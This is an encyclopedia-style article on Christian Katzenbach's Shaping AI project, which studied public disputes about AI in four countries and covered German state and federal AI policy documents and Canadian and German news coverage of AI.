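# Christian Katzenbach and the Shaping AI project on AI controversies in media and policy

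## Katzenbach, the project and its way of studying disputes

Shaping 21st Century AI (Shaping AI) was a social science project that compared public disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) in Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Canada. It ran from early 2021 to early 2024 and covered roughly a decade of disputes, starting in 2012, when deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) began to displace other approaches to AI. The researchers studied what journalists, officials, scientists and campaigners said about AI, whose views received attention, and whether and how the disputes ended.

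Christian Katzenbach led the international team and its German part. He has been a professor of media and communication at the University of Bremen since September 2021. He is also an associated researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, where he used to head a research programme on the digital society. Much of the work listed in HIIG's *Christian Katzenbach, Prof. Dr* concerns who makes the rules of online communication and how much companies rely on software to enforce them.

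His best-known argument about AI is that governments help to bring about the futures they describe. For *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) closely read 14 official texts from China, the United States, France and Germany and found nearly the same story in all four countries: AI is coming whatever anyone does, rivals are already moving, the consequences are uncertain, and so national leaders must act. The futures in the texts differed a good deal, from a French humanist programme to Chinese plans for monitoring social order. Governments then put money and rules behind the story, which makes other paths harder to return to. The texts are good evidence for the story but much weaker evidence for its effects. For the effects, Bareis and Katzenbach rely on older sociological work about expectations, and they grant that resistance and accidents can derail a plan. Shaping AI gave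 Katzenbach a way to study that resistance.

### Teams, money and dates

In Germany, Katzenbach worked with Anna Jobin, Laura Liebig and Licinia Güttel, and later with Lena Henkes. The partner teams and their leads, taken from the University of Warwick's *Shaping 21st Century AI*, appear below with the subject each team published on most.

| Country | Institution | Leads | Main subject of published work |
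|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | University of Bremen and HIIG, Berlin | Christian Katzenbach | Policy |
| United Kingdom | Centre for Interdisciplinary Methods, University of Warwick | Noortje Marres, Michael Castelle | Disputes among researchers and other experts |
| France | médialab, Sciences Po, Paris | Donato Ricci, Dominique Cardon | Methods for public participation |
| Canada | NENIC Lab, INRS, Montreal; Algorithmic Media Observatory, Concordia University | Jonathan Roberge; Fenwick McKelvey | News media, and the AI research sector |

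The teams won 1.7 million euros through the Open Research Area, a scheme in which national funders jointly pay for international social science. The funders were the German Research Foundation (DFG), the French National Research Agency (ANR), and the British and Canadian research councils for the social sciences, ESRC and SSHRC. ANR's *Shaping 21st Century AI* lists the French share as 388,584 euros, a little under a quarter of the total. It gives the start date as December 2020, while HIIG's *Shaping 21st Century AI* says the project ran from February 2021 to January 2024.

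The sources disagree more on the period under study. HIIG and the funders give 2012 to 2021, which was the plan at the time of the application. The Warwick team gives 2012 to 2022, and the Canadian team's report on the research sector, Shaping AI's *Sciences et dissonances*, has the years 2012 to 2023 in its title. The difference matters mainly because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Material that stops in 2021 contains nothing about the chatbot, and material that stops in 2022 covers only its first month. The project's survey of experts, reported in *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026), asked about the years 2012 to 2022 but collected answers between 2021 and 2023, so some respondents may have looked back on the decade after ChatGPT's release.

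### Four countries, three domains

The project planned to study how people argue about AI in the media, policy and research in each of the four countries. For the media, the teams would examine major newspapers and broadcasters, niche websites and social media. For policy, they would collect government initiatives, white papers and regulations, and interview selected experts about how these came to be. For research, they would map publication archives and scientific communities, and send researchers to observe workshops and conferences that dealt with both AI and social questions.

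The project leaves out the United States and China, both of which Bareis and Katzenbach had included. The four countries it covers are all wealthy democracies with AI ambitions of their own, which makes them easier to compare. But the project offers little evidence about disputes in the countries where the largest AI companies have their headquarters, except where those disputes spilled over into the four.

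In practice the teams filled the grid unevenly and did not produce twelve matching studies. The publication list in *Shaping 21st Century AI*, from Bremen's media research centre ZeMKI, leans heavily towards German federal and state policy. Warwick worked mainly on English-language disputes over AI research, including those that extend beyond Britain, and the Canadians wrote about established news media and their country's AI researchers. In a joint journal issue, announced in Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), the French team calls for more public participation in inquiries into AI. The survey of experts comes closest to a direct comparison, since the teams ran it in all four countries.

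Alongside the grid, the project had a fourth strand of participatory workshops. According to its closing summary, DFG's *Shaping 21st Century AI*, the teams held these in all four countries with experts, policymakers and members of civil society groups. The project also included two larger gatherings, a symposium at Concordia in May 2023 and a final conference in Berlin on 29 and 30 January 2024. HIIG says openly that the project aimed both to investigate public engagement and to instigate it. The researchers were therefore participants in the debate they studied, and they openly wanted to widen the range of people whose expertise counts. That aim is respectable, and it is relevant when they judge a particular dispute to be too narrow.

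### Controversy, closure and problematisation

The project's vocabulary comes from science and technology studies, which examines how scientific knowledge and technical systems take shape in society. In this usage, a controversy is a public dispute about both the facts of a technology and what to do about it. A dispute over train fares would not count, because everybody agrees on what a train is and does.

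Closure is the point at which the dispute stops and people take one account of the technology for granted. This can happen because one side wins on the merits, but also because the losing side runs out of money, newspapers lose interest, or a system becomes so common that objecting to it seems pointless. As an example from within the field, ZeMKI points out that many people now use "AI" and "deep learning" as if they meant the same thing, although for most of AI's history they did not. In the original grant description, DFG's *Shaping 21st Century AI*, the teams committed to identifying the main ways closure comes about for AI and the people and organisations behind it.

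Problematisation means defining something as a problem of a certain kind, which usually implies who should solve it. Suppose a court uses software to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and the scores are worse for one ethnic group. Defining the problem as poor data makes it a job for engineers, who can collect better data, while defining it as discrimination by the state makes it a matter for judges and legislators, who might decide to stop using the software. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the choice between them determines much of what happens next, often before anyone has debated a remedy.

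Sociologists had long regarded controversies as useful in some ways, and genetically modified (GM) food shows why. When GM soya and maize reached Europe in the late 1990s, companies and many regulators treated the matter as a question of food safety for specialists to settle. Environmental groups, farmers and shoppers also asked what would happen if modified plants crossed with wild ones, who would own the seed, and whether customers had a right to know what they were eating. People outside the expert committees had thus widened the debate. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops for several years and then tightened its labelling rules, and in 2003 the British government held a national public debate on whether farmers should grow the crops. From cases like this, scholars concluded that disputes expose hidden assumptions and give the people who will live with a technology a chance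 to influence it before its form is fixed.

The Warwick team compared AI with GM food. In the standard account, which Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) takes from earlier policy research, the risks that experts identify directly shape how governments define and rank the problems, until one definition becomes stable. Whether AI would follow the same course was an open question, and there were reasons for doubt from the start. GM flour is a specific product that a government can label, whereas "AI" covers face recognition in schools, scores in courtrooms and chatbots, so a protest against one of these need not affect the others. The history of biotechnology also reflects less well on democracy than the standard account suggests. *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, a collection from McKelvey, Redden and colleagues that shares its name with the Concordia symposium, includes an essay on biotechnology's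 lessons for AI under the heading "Getting democracy wrong".

The project therefore asked whether public argument about AI gives citizens a say or can go on loudly for years without doing so. In the call for the Berlin conference, Shaping AI's *Shifting AI Controversies* (2023), the organisers asked more pointedly whether the public controversies about AI are the ones society ought to be having.

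### How to map a controversy

Controversy mapping is a research method that traces who takes part in a dispute, which issues they raise and how these connect. The project extended the version that the médialab in Paris developed under the name *cartographie de controverses*. Mappers include company press releases, scientific papers and campaigners' complaints without first deciding who is right, because each shows what somebody thought the dispute was about.

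Warwick's study of research disputes is the project's most fully documented use of the method, and Shaping AI describes it in enough detail to follow stage by stage.

1. In autumn 2021 the team asked British experts on AI and society to name the most important AI controversies of the previous ten years, including any that others might have overlooked.
2. From the answers it picked five cases for which respondents had suggested comparatively many research publications. "Research" was a broad term here and took in think-tank reports and investigative journalism. One of the five concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending, which became notorious after the newsroom ProPublica published its investigation "Machine Bias" in 2016.
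3. For each case it assembled a set of English-language posts from Twitter, a forum that the experts themselves had pointed to, along with Reddit and Discord.
4. It analysed each set for the topics of disagreement, the kinds of people and organisations taking part, and the "style of engagement". The last of these is a measurement: how many replies a post drew directly, and how long the chains of successive replies grew. Fifty people each answering once makes a wide, shallow pattern. Two people answering each other fifty times makes a narrow, deep one.
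5. It put together a dossier on every case, with a timeline, a list of actors, the key documents and the Twitter analysis.
6. On 10 March 2023 it brought about 35 experts from science, government, industry, activism and the arts to a workshop in London, where small groups reviewed the dossiers.

At the workshop, the groups drew an outline of each dispute on a printed grid. They asked how relevant its issues were, how many kinds of people took part, how broad its scope was and where responsibility for the problem lay. Then they used plasticine to model the dispute they would rather have had. Requiring participants to judge whether a controversy was in good or bad shape was a bigger departure from ordinary mapping than the plasticine. A map can show that policymakers were absent from an argument, but the project also had a view of what public argument is for, which is needed to call that absence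 a defect.

Twitter gives a highly partial view, as Shaping AI acknowledges, and using English-language posts biases it further towards Britain and North America. The team invited the experts from the 2021 consultation to the workshop, which was meant to correct for this. They are well placed to spot a misreading of a dispute they know. They are less likely to notice a dispute that their whole circle had missed, although finding overlooked disputes was one of the stated purposes.

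### AI as both problem and solution

The twelve cells were meant to share the question of how AI has been, in HIIG's words, "repeatedly constructed as both a problem and a solution". "Constructed" here means that somebody presented AI in that light and that others might have presented it differently, not that anything was made up.

In disputes over online hate speech, for example, AI can be presented as both the solution and the problem. A platform company has more posts than its staff can read, so it offers automatic filtering as the solution. Critics then treat the filter as the problem, objecting that it removes lawful posts and that nobody outside the company can see why. The company may respond with a better filter, again presenting AI as the solution. Katzenbach titled a 2021 article on this subject "AI will fix this", after the promise that AI will solve such problems.

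A researcher can turn the phrase into questions about any text: what problem the speaker names, whether AI appears as the solution or the cause, who is supposed to act, and when that changed. The same questions apply to a ministry's white paper, a newspaper report and a dispute at a scientific conference, so the three domains can be compared. The interesting findings concern who defined AI as a solution or a cause, and when. Concluding only that it is both would be close to trivial, since people have said the same about most large technologies.

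HIIG notes that the scope of "AI" was never fully fixed during these years. A newspaper might write about "algorithms" or "big data" in 2013 and call much the same software "AI" in 2018. A search for "AI" would then show a new debate emerging, even though part of the change was in the label.

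## German policy documents and interviews

The German team left the definition of AI to the governments and treated a document as AI policy if its authors used the term. While gathering federal papers, the researchers noticed that the states were also publishing AI policies. They write in HIIG's *Artificial Intelligence made in X* that this surprised them because Germany already had a national strategy.

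The 16 states matter because they run schools, universities and the police, and they carry out federal law. When the federal government promises new AI professorships, for example, the states have to plan and create them.

### Thirty-four documents from sixteen states

Between March and September 2021 the researchers searched the state governments' central websites for "Künstliche Intelligenz" and its abbreviation "KI". They took at least one document from every state. Where a state had several, they kept only those that mentioned AI repeatedly or gave it a section of its own.

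*AI Federalism* (Jobin, Güttel and colleagues, 2021), a working paper with first results, covers 40 documents, three of them from joint conferences of the federal government and the states. The later journal version covers 34, dated 2016 to 2021, so leaving out the joint papers would explain only half the difference. State governments and their chancelleries issued most of the documents, though private companies wrote or co-wrote four and a research organisation wrote one. Baden-Württemberg, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia supplied four each, while Saarland and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania had little to say about AI.

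The team then coded the texts in MAXQDA, a program for attaching labels to passages. They coded inductively, drawing their categories from the documents instead of starting with a fixed list. They coded a document in full if its title mentioned AI, and otherwise only the passages on AI. Some codes recorded where a state wanted to use AI, others what kind of effort it was making (such as claiming leadership or offering to cooperate), and others how it talked about the technology.

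Inductive coding suits a field whose vocabulary is still unsettled, but a different team might have divided the same texts differently. A more serious limit is that the search would miss a police force's purchase of forecasting software if the documents did not call it AI. It would probably also miss a critical report that a data protection commissioner had published on a separate website.

### From a speech to a code

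On 10 October 2019, Bavaria's minister-president, Markus Söder, presented a two-billion-euro technology programme to the state parliament. In *Hightech Agenda Bavaria*, which is part of the collection, Söder (2019) promised 360 million euros for AI and 100 AI professorships, then compared Bavaria's plans with those of other German states. He had heard that Baden-Württemberg wanted only 20 new chairs. He said Schleswig-Holstein claimed to be "playing a leading role nationwide" but was investing 4.5 million euros, less than 1.5 percent of Bavaria's investment.

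Söder's arithmetic is correct if he meant the AI money alone, since 4.5 million is 1.25 percent of 360 million. But Bavaria's money was to cover four years and he gave no period for Schleswig-Holstein's, so the comparison may not be fair. He then called AI the steam engine of the new digital world and warned that Bavaria must not be left behind.

The programme's title does not mention AI, so the team analysed only passages like this one. In the team's scheme, the remark about Schleswig-Holstein fits the code for leadership claims, and the steam engine fits the codes for rhetoric. The team discusses the boast under its cooperation theme, which also covers whom a state competes with, and adds that such open rivalry was an exception among the documents.

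The codes record what Söder claimed, whether or not his figures were right. They also clearly show the speech's problematisation, in which the problem is that Bavaria might have too little AI and the solution is more money and more professors. The AI chapter of the speech mentions ethics as a possible subject for one of the new chairs.

### What the states wanted from AI

Across all 34 documents the team found five themes:

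- Research came up most often, closely followed by the economy, and the states usually treated the two together. They wanted universities to pass knowledge on to local companies and built networks for this purpose, such as KI.NRW in North Rhine-Westphalia and BREMEN.AI in Bremen. They also wanted more trained specialists.
- States chose partners and rivals. Those near the French border tended to look to France, several claimed a leading position within Germany, and China and the United States served as the usual foreign yardsticks.
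- Many documents contained ethical principles and plans to consult citizens. Saxony named transparency and non-discrimination as fundamental values, while Hesse planned a citizens' dialogue with workshops and hackathons.
- The proposed uses of AI tended to match what a state already did for a living, such as making cars in Baden-Württemberg or banking in Hesse. Public administration, schools and hospitals also appeared.
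- The language often came from marketing. Bremen, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein each advertised AI "made in" their own state, much as the federal government advertised AI made in Germany.

Nearly all of this material presents AI as the solution to the danger of economic decline. When citizens are described as part of a problem, it is usually that they know too little about AI to accept it, and the proposed remedy is to inform them.

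### Which strategy came first

The team also ordered the documents by date. Between 2016 and 2018, several states published digital strategies that rarely mentioned AI. The national AI strategy followed, and then a rush of state strategies, most of them in 2019 and 2020. Saxony's, from September 2021, was the last in the collection. Here too, some of the change may have been only in terminology.

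Both versions of the study date the national strategy to October 2018 and say that Baden-Württemberg followed in early November as the first state. Government records show that Baden-Württemberg's strategy came first. On 18 July 2018 the federal government issued a paper of key points that promised a full strategy by the end of November (Bundesregierung, 2018). Baden-Württemberg presented its own strategy on 6 November. In its press release that day, *Baden-Württemberg Vorreiter für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2018), the state government still expected the federal strategy in the middle of the month. The federal cabinet adopted the national strategy on 15 November, according to the federal government's letter sending it to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states (Bundesregierung, 2018).

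Baden-Württemberg therefore acted nine days before the federal cabinet adopted the national strategy. The rush of 2019 and 2020 did follow the strategy, so the general sequence is right. But Jobin and colleagues also write that Baden-Württemberg echoed the national strategy when it set out to create an AI "ecosystem", and the dates rule out an echo of the adopted text. The state may have taken the word from the July paper or from drafts, since it was one of four states that took part in the federal preparations. It could equally have influenced the national strategy.

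According to the same press release, Baden-Württemberg wanted to be able to spend up to 100 million euros on battery research and on co-financing projects under the coming federal strategy. A state may have hurried to have a plan ready because it hoped for federal money. The team raises this possibility in its journal version and leaves it open.

Imitation also played a part in AI policy. For *Technologischer Wandel trifft Politikfeldwandel*, Goldmann (2022) interviewed officials about how the policy came about. One from Schleswig-Holstein recalled noticing how many countries had published AI strategies and concluding that their state should have one too.

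### Normalisation in federal policy

Liebig, Jobin and colleagues (2024), in *Situating AI policy*, combined a content analysis of policy documents with expert interviews to study AI policy at the federal level. They found that AI became established in the institutions of federal politics late, but then held a powerful place in them. Policymakers concentrated on funding research and supporting industry through networks, and gave much less attention to inequality, discrimination and political economy (questions such as who owns AI and who profits from it).

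Goldmann, writing from outside the project, traced how this happened through strategy papers and 12 interviews with 14 experts, held between September and November 2020. The federal research ministry had funded computer science for decades, but "KI" did not appear in its organisation chart until 2018. The economics and labour ministries then joined it in leading work on the national strategy, and the three met weekly from July to November 2018. Officials disagreed about why the labour ministry was included. Some cited AI's expected effects on jobs, while others cited the need to give both governing parties a share.

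Funding followed the same order of importance. Goldmann reports an allocation of 170 million euros to the research ministry, 147 million to the economics ministry and 74 million to the labour ministry. She found that state officials saw AI as a matter for investment, not regulation. This agrees well with the project's findings, but she interviewed state officials only in the seven states with the most developed AI policy, where officials were likely to be enthusiastic about AI.

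Her interviews suggest less rivalry between German states than Söder's speech does. The officials from the seven states, including Bavaria, mostly saw other countries as their competitors and reported little competition inside Germany. The two kinds of evidence need not contradict each other, because a politician addressing his parliament has reasons to boast that a civil servant in an interview does not.

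Liebig and colleagues conclude that German policymakers evade controversies by normalising AI. By this they mean that policymakers take AI's spread through every sector of society for granted and deal with the issues it raises through existing routines and institutions. For example, the health ministry would handle a question about diagnostic software, and the transport ministry one about driverless cars. Both ministries might give competent answers without anybody having asked whether the country wants AI in all these sectors.

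Taking AI's spread for granted recalls the story of inevitability that Bareis and Katzenbach found in national strategies. This normalisation also closely resembles closure, but it may prevent a dispute from starting rather than end one. The German AI Policy Dataset is a starting point for rechecking the document analysis. DFG lists it among the project's outputs under six authors, including Liebig and Katzenbach.

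### Was there a dispute to evade?

Government papers are a poor place to look for dissent because ministries usually settle their differences before they publish a strategy and have little reason to print their critics' arguments. A lack of disagreement in these papers is therefore weak evidence that there is little disagreement in the country.

On the day the federal government published its key points for an AI strategy, Fanta and Kurz (2018) mocked it in *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie* for invoking the blessings of AI, above all for German business. They also drew attention to its plan to open public data to commercial use.

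Lemke, Trein and Varone ran a much larger test in *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*. They coded 6,421 statements by parties, ministries, companies, interest groups and scientists: 2,081 from debates in the Bundestag (the federal parliament), 3,762 from the government's consultation on the national strategy, and 578 from a sample of newspaper articles. The parliamentary and press material covers roughly the year before and the year after the strategy. For each statement, they recorded the speaker and the policy area the speaker connected with AI, using an established international list. They then drew networks linking speakers to issues.

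Most speakers treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation. In parliament, every party, including those in opposition, closely linked AI to technology and domestic commerce. The economic emphasis in the project's documents therefore did not result only from studying government texts. Köstler and Ossewaarde, who studied government and the press together, also describe a vision of AI tied to existing political and business interests.

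The opposition, however, added its own subjects. The Left connected AI with civil rights and social welfare, the Greens with the environment and transport, and the far-right AfD with crime and civil rights. Lemke and colleagues also compared the attention each forum gave to different issues with the priorities in the national strategy. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the consultation scored 0.9, the newspapers 0.77 and parliament only 0.51. Researchers who studied only the strategy and the consultation would therefore have missed much of the parliamentary debate. Companies, business associations and scientists had dominated the consultation.

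That still does not show a controversy. The coding recorded which issue a speaker raised but not which side they took, so a member of parliament who praised AI for protecting civil rights would count the same as one who feared for them. Lemke and colleagues also found little direct conflict in the consultation. Business and citizen groups mostly talked past each other because they cared about different policy areas.

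Their own explanation is that the debate was fragmented. Each ministry talked mainly about its own field, and the governing parties had deliberately left digital matters to the ministries already responsible for them. Lemke and colleagues and the Shaping AI team describe much the same arrangement, but the former regard it as a failure to steer the debate and the latter see normalisation. The evidence for the arrangement is good. The evidence that policymakers used it to evade controversy is weaker, because a government that failed to bring the arguments together would have produced similar documents.

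### Expert commissions, Brussels and consulted citizens

Some of the missing debate took place in temporary bodies. Goldmann points to the government's Data Ethics Commission and a parliamentary inquiry commission on AI, which both first met in September 2018. Their reports dealt with risks more fully than the strategies did. In its report, which reached the government in October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission proposed sorting AI systems into a pyramid of risk classes. An official answer to a parliamentary question in early 2022 suggests that the ministries had hardly used the pyramid since.

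In Germany, a critical proposal from an official body made little difference, as one would expect from normalisation. But according to earlier research that Lemke and colleagues cite, the commission's ideas were highly influential at European level, and the German government helped steer the European Union towards risk-based rules. This is a serious objection to the word "evading". German policymakers may have left regulation out of their strategies because they expected it to come from the EU, and some of them were working to bring it about.

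The objection holds only in part, because the European Commission did not present its draft AI Act until spring 2021. Most of the state strategies had already appeared by then, so most states had no draft law to defer to when they wrote them. States could also have written rules for their own use of AI. Schleswig-Holstein did so in 2022, with a law that covers AI in its public administration. The researchers had finished collecting documents a year earlier, which suggests that the lack of regulation in their documents was partly due to when they were collected.

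The state papers' passages on ethics and consultation are harder to interpret. The researchers found "surprisingly many" proposals for citizen participation. But according to HIIG, they interpreted these proposals as leaving no room to question the push for AI and serving to win acceptance for it. A press release from the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg only partly supports this reading. In it, the state's digital minister, Thomas Strobl, described AI that protects personal data as a decisive competitive advantage. But the minister-president, Winfried Kretschmann, called for ethically grounded rules and said that AI is a social challenge as well as an economic one.

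The charge that citizens' forums merely produce acceptance would look weak if such a forum had led a state to drop or redesign an AI project. Strategy papers cannot show whether consultations can change anything, because governments write these papers before most of the consultations have taken place.

### German policy in 2025 and 2026

In more recent federal policy, Germany still handles AI mostly through existing institutions. The one clear exception is the digital ministry that a new government created in May 2025. The Liberals and the Greens had called for such a ministry in opposition, but the coalition they joined in 2021 did not set one up.

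The assumption that AI should spread everywhere has, if anything, become more explicit. The federal High-Tech Agenda of July 2025, which shares its name with Söder's programme, makes AI one of six key technologies and aims for a tenth of economic output to be based on AI by 2030. The commission on competition and AI also approaches the subject from the economic side. But competition policy can be used against the power of a few large companies, which would address a part of the political economy that Liebig and colleagues found German policy neglecting.

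## News coverage in Germany and Canada

In their closing summary for the DFG, the researchers reported that economic narratives dominated early discussion of AI in both the media and policy. Journalists often wrote about AI as a business opportunity or technical advance, and less as something people disagreed about.

They state this finding for the project as a whole, but the published evidence for it is uneven. Their publication list has two conference talks on German news coverage but no journal article or book chapter devoted to it. Jobin, Liebig and Katzenbach spoke in Paris in 2022 about how technology comes to matter in the media, and Liebig spoke in Bremen in 2023 about agenda-setting in the German AI debate. Outsiders can check very little from a talk, so the evidence they can check comes mainly from the Canadian team's work and, for Germany, from studies by researchers outside the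 project.

### Seven thousand Canadian articles

In *Training the News* (2022), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues asked how AI became newsworthy in Canada. The French edition, *Entraîner l'actualité*, followed a year later. The researchers collected 7,244 articles published between 2012 and 2021 in the Globe and Mail, the Toronto Star, La Presse, Le Devoir and the magazine Maclean's. They had wanted to include 13 publications but could not afford the data.

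The team then used two kinds of software to analyse the articles. One picked out the names of people and organisations. The other, a topic model, grouped articles that used similar words. The team tried three common topic models, found the results lopsided or meaningless, and settled on a fourth, Top2Vec. This approach is reasonable, but it means that the researchers chose the model partly by their own sense of what a sensible topic looks like.

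The collection also contained a lot of irrelevant material. "IA", the French abbreviation for AI, brought in stories about the insurer iA Financial Group, and video game reviewers use the same term for computer-controlled characters. One cluster consisted of Toronto Star reports on junior hockey in Quebec, written by a program called Wordsmith. The newspaper labelled them, but its owner had not publicised the experiment. The team found hardly any debate in the press about how AI might affect journalism.

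In the two French-language newspapers, 1,108 of 3,318 articles, or a third, ran in the business pages, more than in any other section. The report's summary puts the share at nearly 45 percent, which does not match the count in its main text. The English-language data did not include the section. Business was also a frequent topic, with 2,526 articles on business, the economy and the funding of AI, and 2,010 on possible uses in areas such as health care, transport and farming.

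Until 2016, journalists mostly explained what AI was and what it would soon do. Between 2017 and 2020 they wrote far more about it, and disputes began to appear. After 2020 the volume of coverage levelled off. Journalists increasingly took AI's presence for granted, though they also wrote more about technical failures and ethical problems.

Canadian news articles relied heavily on a few computer scientists. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) counted nearly 500 mentions of Yoshua Bengio in 344 articles. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning and founded the Mila institute in Montreal. The most-cited critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, had 71 mentions, and social scientists barely appeared.

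The contrast is striking, but counting names does not show what anyone said. An article in which Bengio worried about autonomous weapons would add as much to his total as one about a new laboratory. Dandurand and colleagues treat him as a spokesman for the AI sector because he had built his career on its success. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and they argued that the letter drew attention away from present harms and promoted "responsible AI". If signing that letter does not count as criticism, it is hard to see what Bengio could have said that would.

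### How a controversy goes cold

In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) examined why news coverage seldom conveyed the disagreements about AI that existed in research and policy, whereas studies of controversy usually start from disputes that are already prominent. They call a dispute among experts or activists a "cold controversy" when news coverage leaves it out or plays it down, and they call the processes that make a controversy cold "freezing out". They found that routine dealings between journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and governments built up and promoted Canada's AI sector. On this account, freezing out doesn't require anyone to suppress a story, and in that respect it resembles the normalisation that Liebig and colleagues found in German policy.

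The team interviewed 14 journalists between June and September 2021, and their accounts suggest how the routine works. Canadian newspapers' revenue had fallen from 4.9 billion to 1.9 billion dollars since 2008, and about 3,000 of 13,500 full-time journalism jobs had disappeared. Editors rarely dictated an angle, but everyone in the newsroom understood that a story had to attract readers. Reporters with little space cannot explain how a neural network learns, so they write instead about what AI will do for patients or employment.

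Reporters need an expert to explain AI, and one interviewee thought the people who make it were the obvious choice. But these computer scientists also predict where the technology will lead. A reporter who does not know the field well is poorly placed to challenge their predictions, and may report them much as if they described something that already works. Dandurand and colleagues give the example of Element AI, a Montreal start-up that the press presented as a rival to Google and Facebook. The company never fulfilled those ambitions, and its owners sold it in 2020.

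Newspapers did cover some disputes, such as those over Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that planned a district full of sensors in Toronto, and Clearview AI, which sold face recognition to police forces. Journalists later stopped covering them, which the team counts as closure because the debate no longer seems worth reporting, even if nobody has settled it. Much of the remaining criticism took the form of "ethics", which the team considers convenient for companies that prefer voluntary principles to laws.

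Canada's federal government alone had put more than 1.5 billion dollars into AI, and universities, companies and ministries worked closely together to spend such money. The team also noticed that the press paid little attention to these ties, which never became a subject of dispute. None of the 14 journalists raised them as a question for democracy, although the businessman Jim Balsillie had publicly criticised the strategy behind them.

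It is less clear how much of this is specific to AI, since newspapers drop nearly every story sooner or later. To show that something cooled the disputes over AI in particular, one could compare them with coverage of another contested technology, such as oil pipelines or GM food, to see whether reporters covered those for longer. The coverage was also not uniformly cold. Blottière (2023), in a thesis based on the same 14 interviews, describes how a lack of concrete results soon shifted the balance and exposed AI's failures.

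The interviews are nevertheless the most valuable part of the Canadian work, because an archive of printed articles does not show why editors chose them or which proposed stories they turned down. The interviews provide only part of this information. The team had listed about 60 possible interviewees, and the 14 it spoke to (13 of them men) had all reported on AI. An editor who decided that police software was not worth an article would appear in neither the archive nor the interviews.

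### What German newspapers did with the government's story

German newspapers accepted much of the federal government's economic account of AI but criticized other parts of its strategy. Köstler and Ossewaarde (2021), in *The making of AI society*, compared 19 government documents with 47 articles from the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), Die Welt, Die Zeit and the tageszeitung (taz), all from March 2018 to November 2019. They coded each text for the problem it presented, the causes it gave, whether it presented the expected changes as good or bad, and the actions it recommended.

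On the economy, the newspapers largely repeated what the government said. They described AI as inevitable, wrote of a worldwide race and urged Germany to invest before it fell behind. Köstler and Ossewaarde had expected the left-leaning taz and Die Zeit to be more critical than the conservative FAZ and Die Welt, but found no significant difference.

The newspapers found the strategy vague, a criticism Köstler and Ossewaarde sum up with the image of a "black box". They also found that journalists portrayed the government's "ethical AI" as a "fig leaf" for existing interests. In one of the harshest passages, the FAZ described ethical AI as a way to justify the status quo and avoid larger questions about power and wealth. Die Zeit argued that better data alone would not remove discrimination from software, because developers also build in their own prejudices.

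This is more disagreement than the project's summary suggests. But 47 articles can show only that such criticism existed, not how common it was. Köstler and Ossewaarde chose articles that commented on the national strategy, then widened the search with the words "competition", "participation" and "innovation". Two of those words are likely to bring in economic stories, and articles about a government strategy are likely to repeat the government's claims, if only to criticise them.

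The Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence (MeMo:KI), a German research programme that combines media analysis with opinion surveys, is the better source for proportions. In *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) analysed 4,968 articles published between 2018 and 2021 in 34 widely read German outlets. They included only articles that mentioned AI in the headline or opening paragraph, which avoids much of the noise in the Canadian data. Their topic model produced 25 usable topics, which they sorted into six groups: economy, science, technology, politics, ethics and society, and arts and culture.

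The economy was the largest group, with seven topics ranging from trade fairs to smart products. Its share fell during 2018, when the shares of politics and ethics grew, and rose again at the start of the pandemic. Kieslich and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Fischer and Puschmann of more than 16,000 German articles and blog posts from 2005 to 2020. Business was the largest category there too, at 42.5 percent of coverage, but society and politics made up a substantial 31.5 percent. Technology accounted for the remaining 26 percent.

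The amount of coverage depended heavily on events. It more than doubled between early 2018 and early 2019, around the publication of the national strategy, and fell sharply when the pandemic began. Regional newspapers cut back most, at one point to between a fifth and a third of their peak. Someone who read only a regional newspaper and didn't seek out news about AI might therefore have seen very little in 2020, critical or otherwise.

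An article's topic, like that of the political statements Lemke and colleagues coded, does not show which side anyone took. The programme's regular monitoring partly addresses this problem. *Media analysis*, from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), reports that coders have examined articles from the 34 outlets every month since 2021. Economic matters, especially gains in efficiency, have dominated, and reports on opportunities have outnumbered reports on risks. But the coders assign each article a single topic based on its headline and opening paragraph, so an objection further down does not affect the classification.

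These counts don't measure what readers took from the coverage. The owner of a small firm might read an article about efficiency and see a way to save money, while a translator might see the end of a career. Surveys can measure whether people who read more about AI worry less about it, but any such link might exist because people who already like technology read more about it.

### After ChatGPT

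Business had dominated German coverage of AI, but articles about ChatGPT quoted scientists almost as often as people from companies. For *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied 905 articles on text-generating AI published in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Of the 1,247 times an article quoted somebody on the technology, people from companies accounted for 30.07 percent, scientists for 29.83 percent, and politicians and officials for only 12 percent.

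The newspapers quoted people with relevant expertise 730 times. In 41 percent of these cases, the person had practical expertise in building AI systems, mostly from working for an AI or software company. Another 25 percent offered ethical assessments, and only 20 percent were researchers with expertise in how the technology works. The newspapers therefore quoted many professors but relatively few independent people explaining whether a company's technical claims were right. Lüders and colleagues treat these figures as tentative because two coders did not agree often enough on what kind of expert each person was.

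In the counts of who spoke, Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, 32 times. These counts don't measure whose vision of AI prevailed, since an article that quotes Altman once and then discusses his prediction for ten paragraphs still counts as one appearance.

British coverage after ChatGPT's release seems to have been more negative than the Canadian findings suggest. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13 percent were about positive uses of AI.

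On the other hand, the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from research that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take claims about AI at face value. Both descriptions can be true, because a frightening headline and an enthusiastic one may rest on the same company's account of what its product can do. A darker tone therefore does not show that newsrooms have found new sources.

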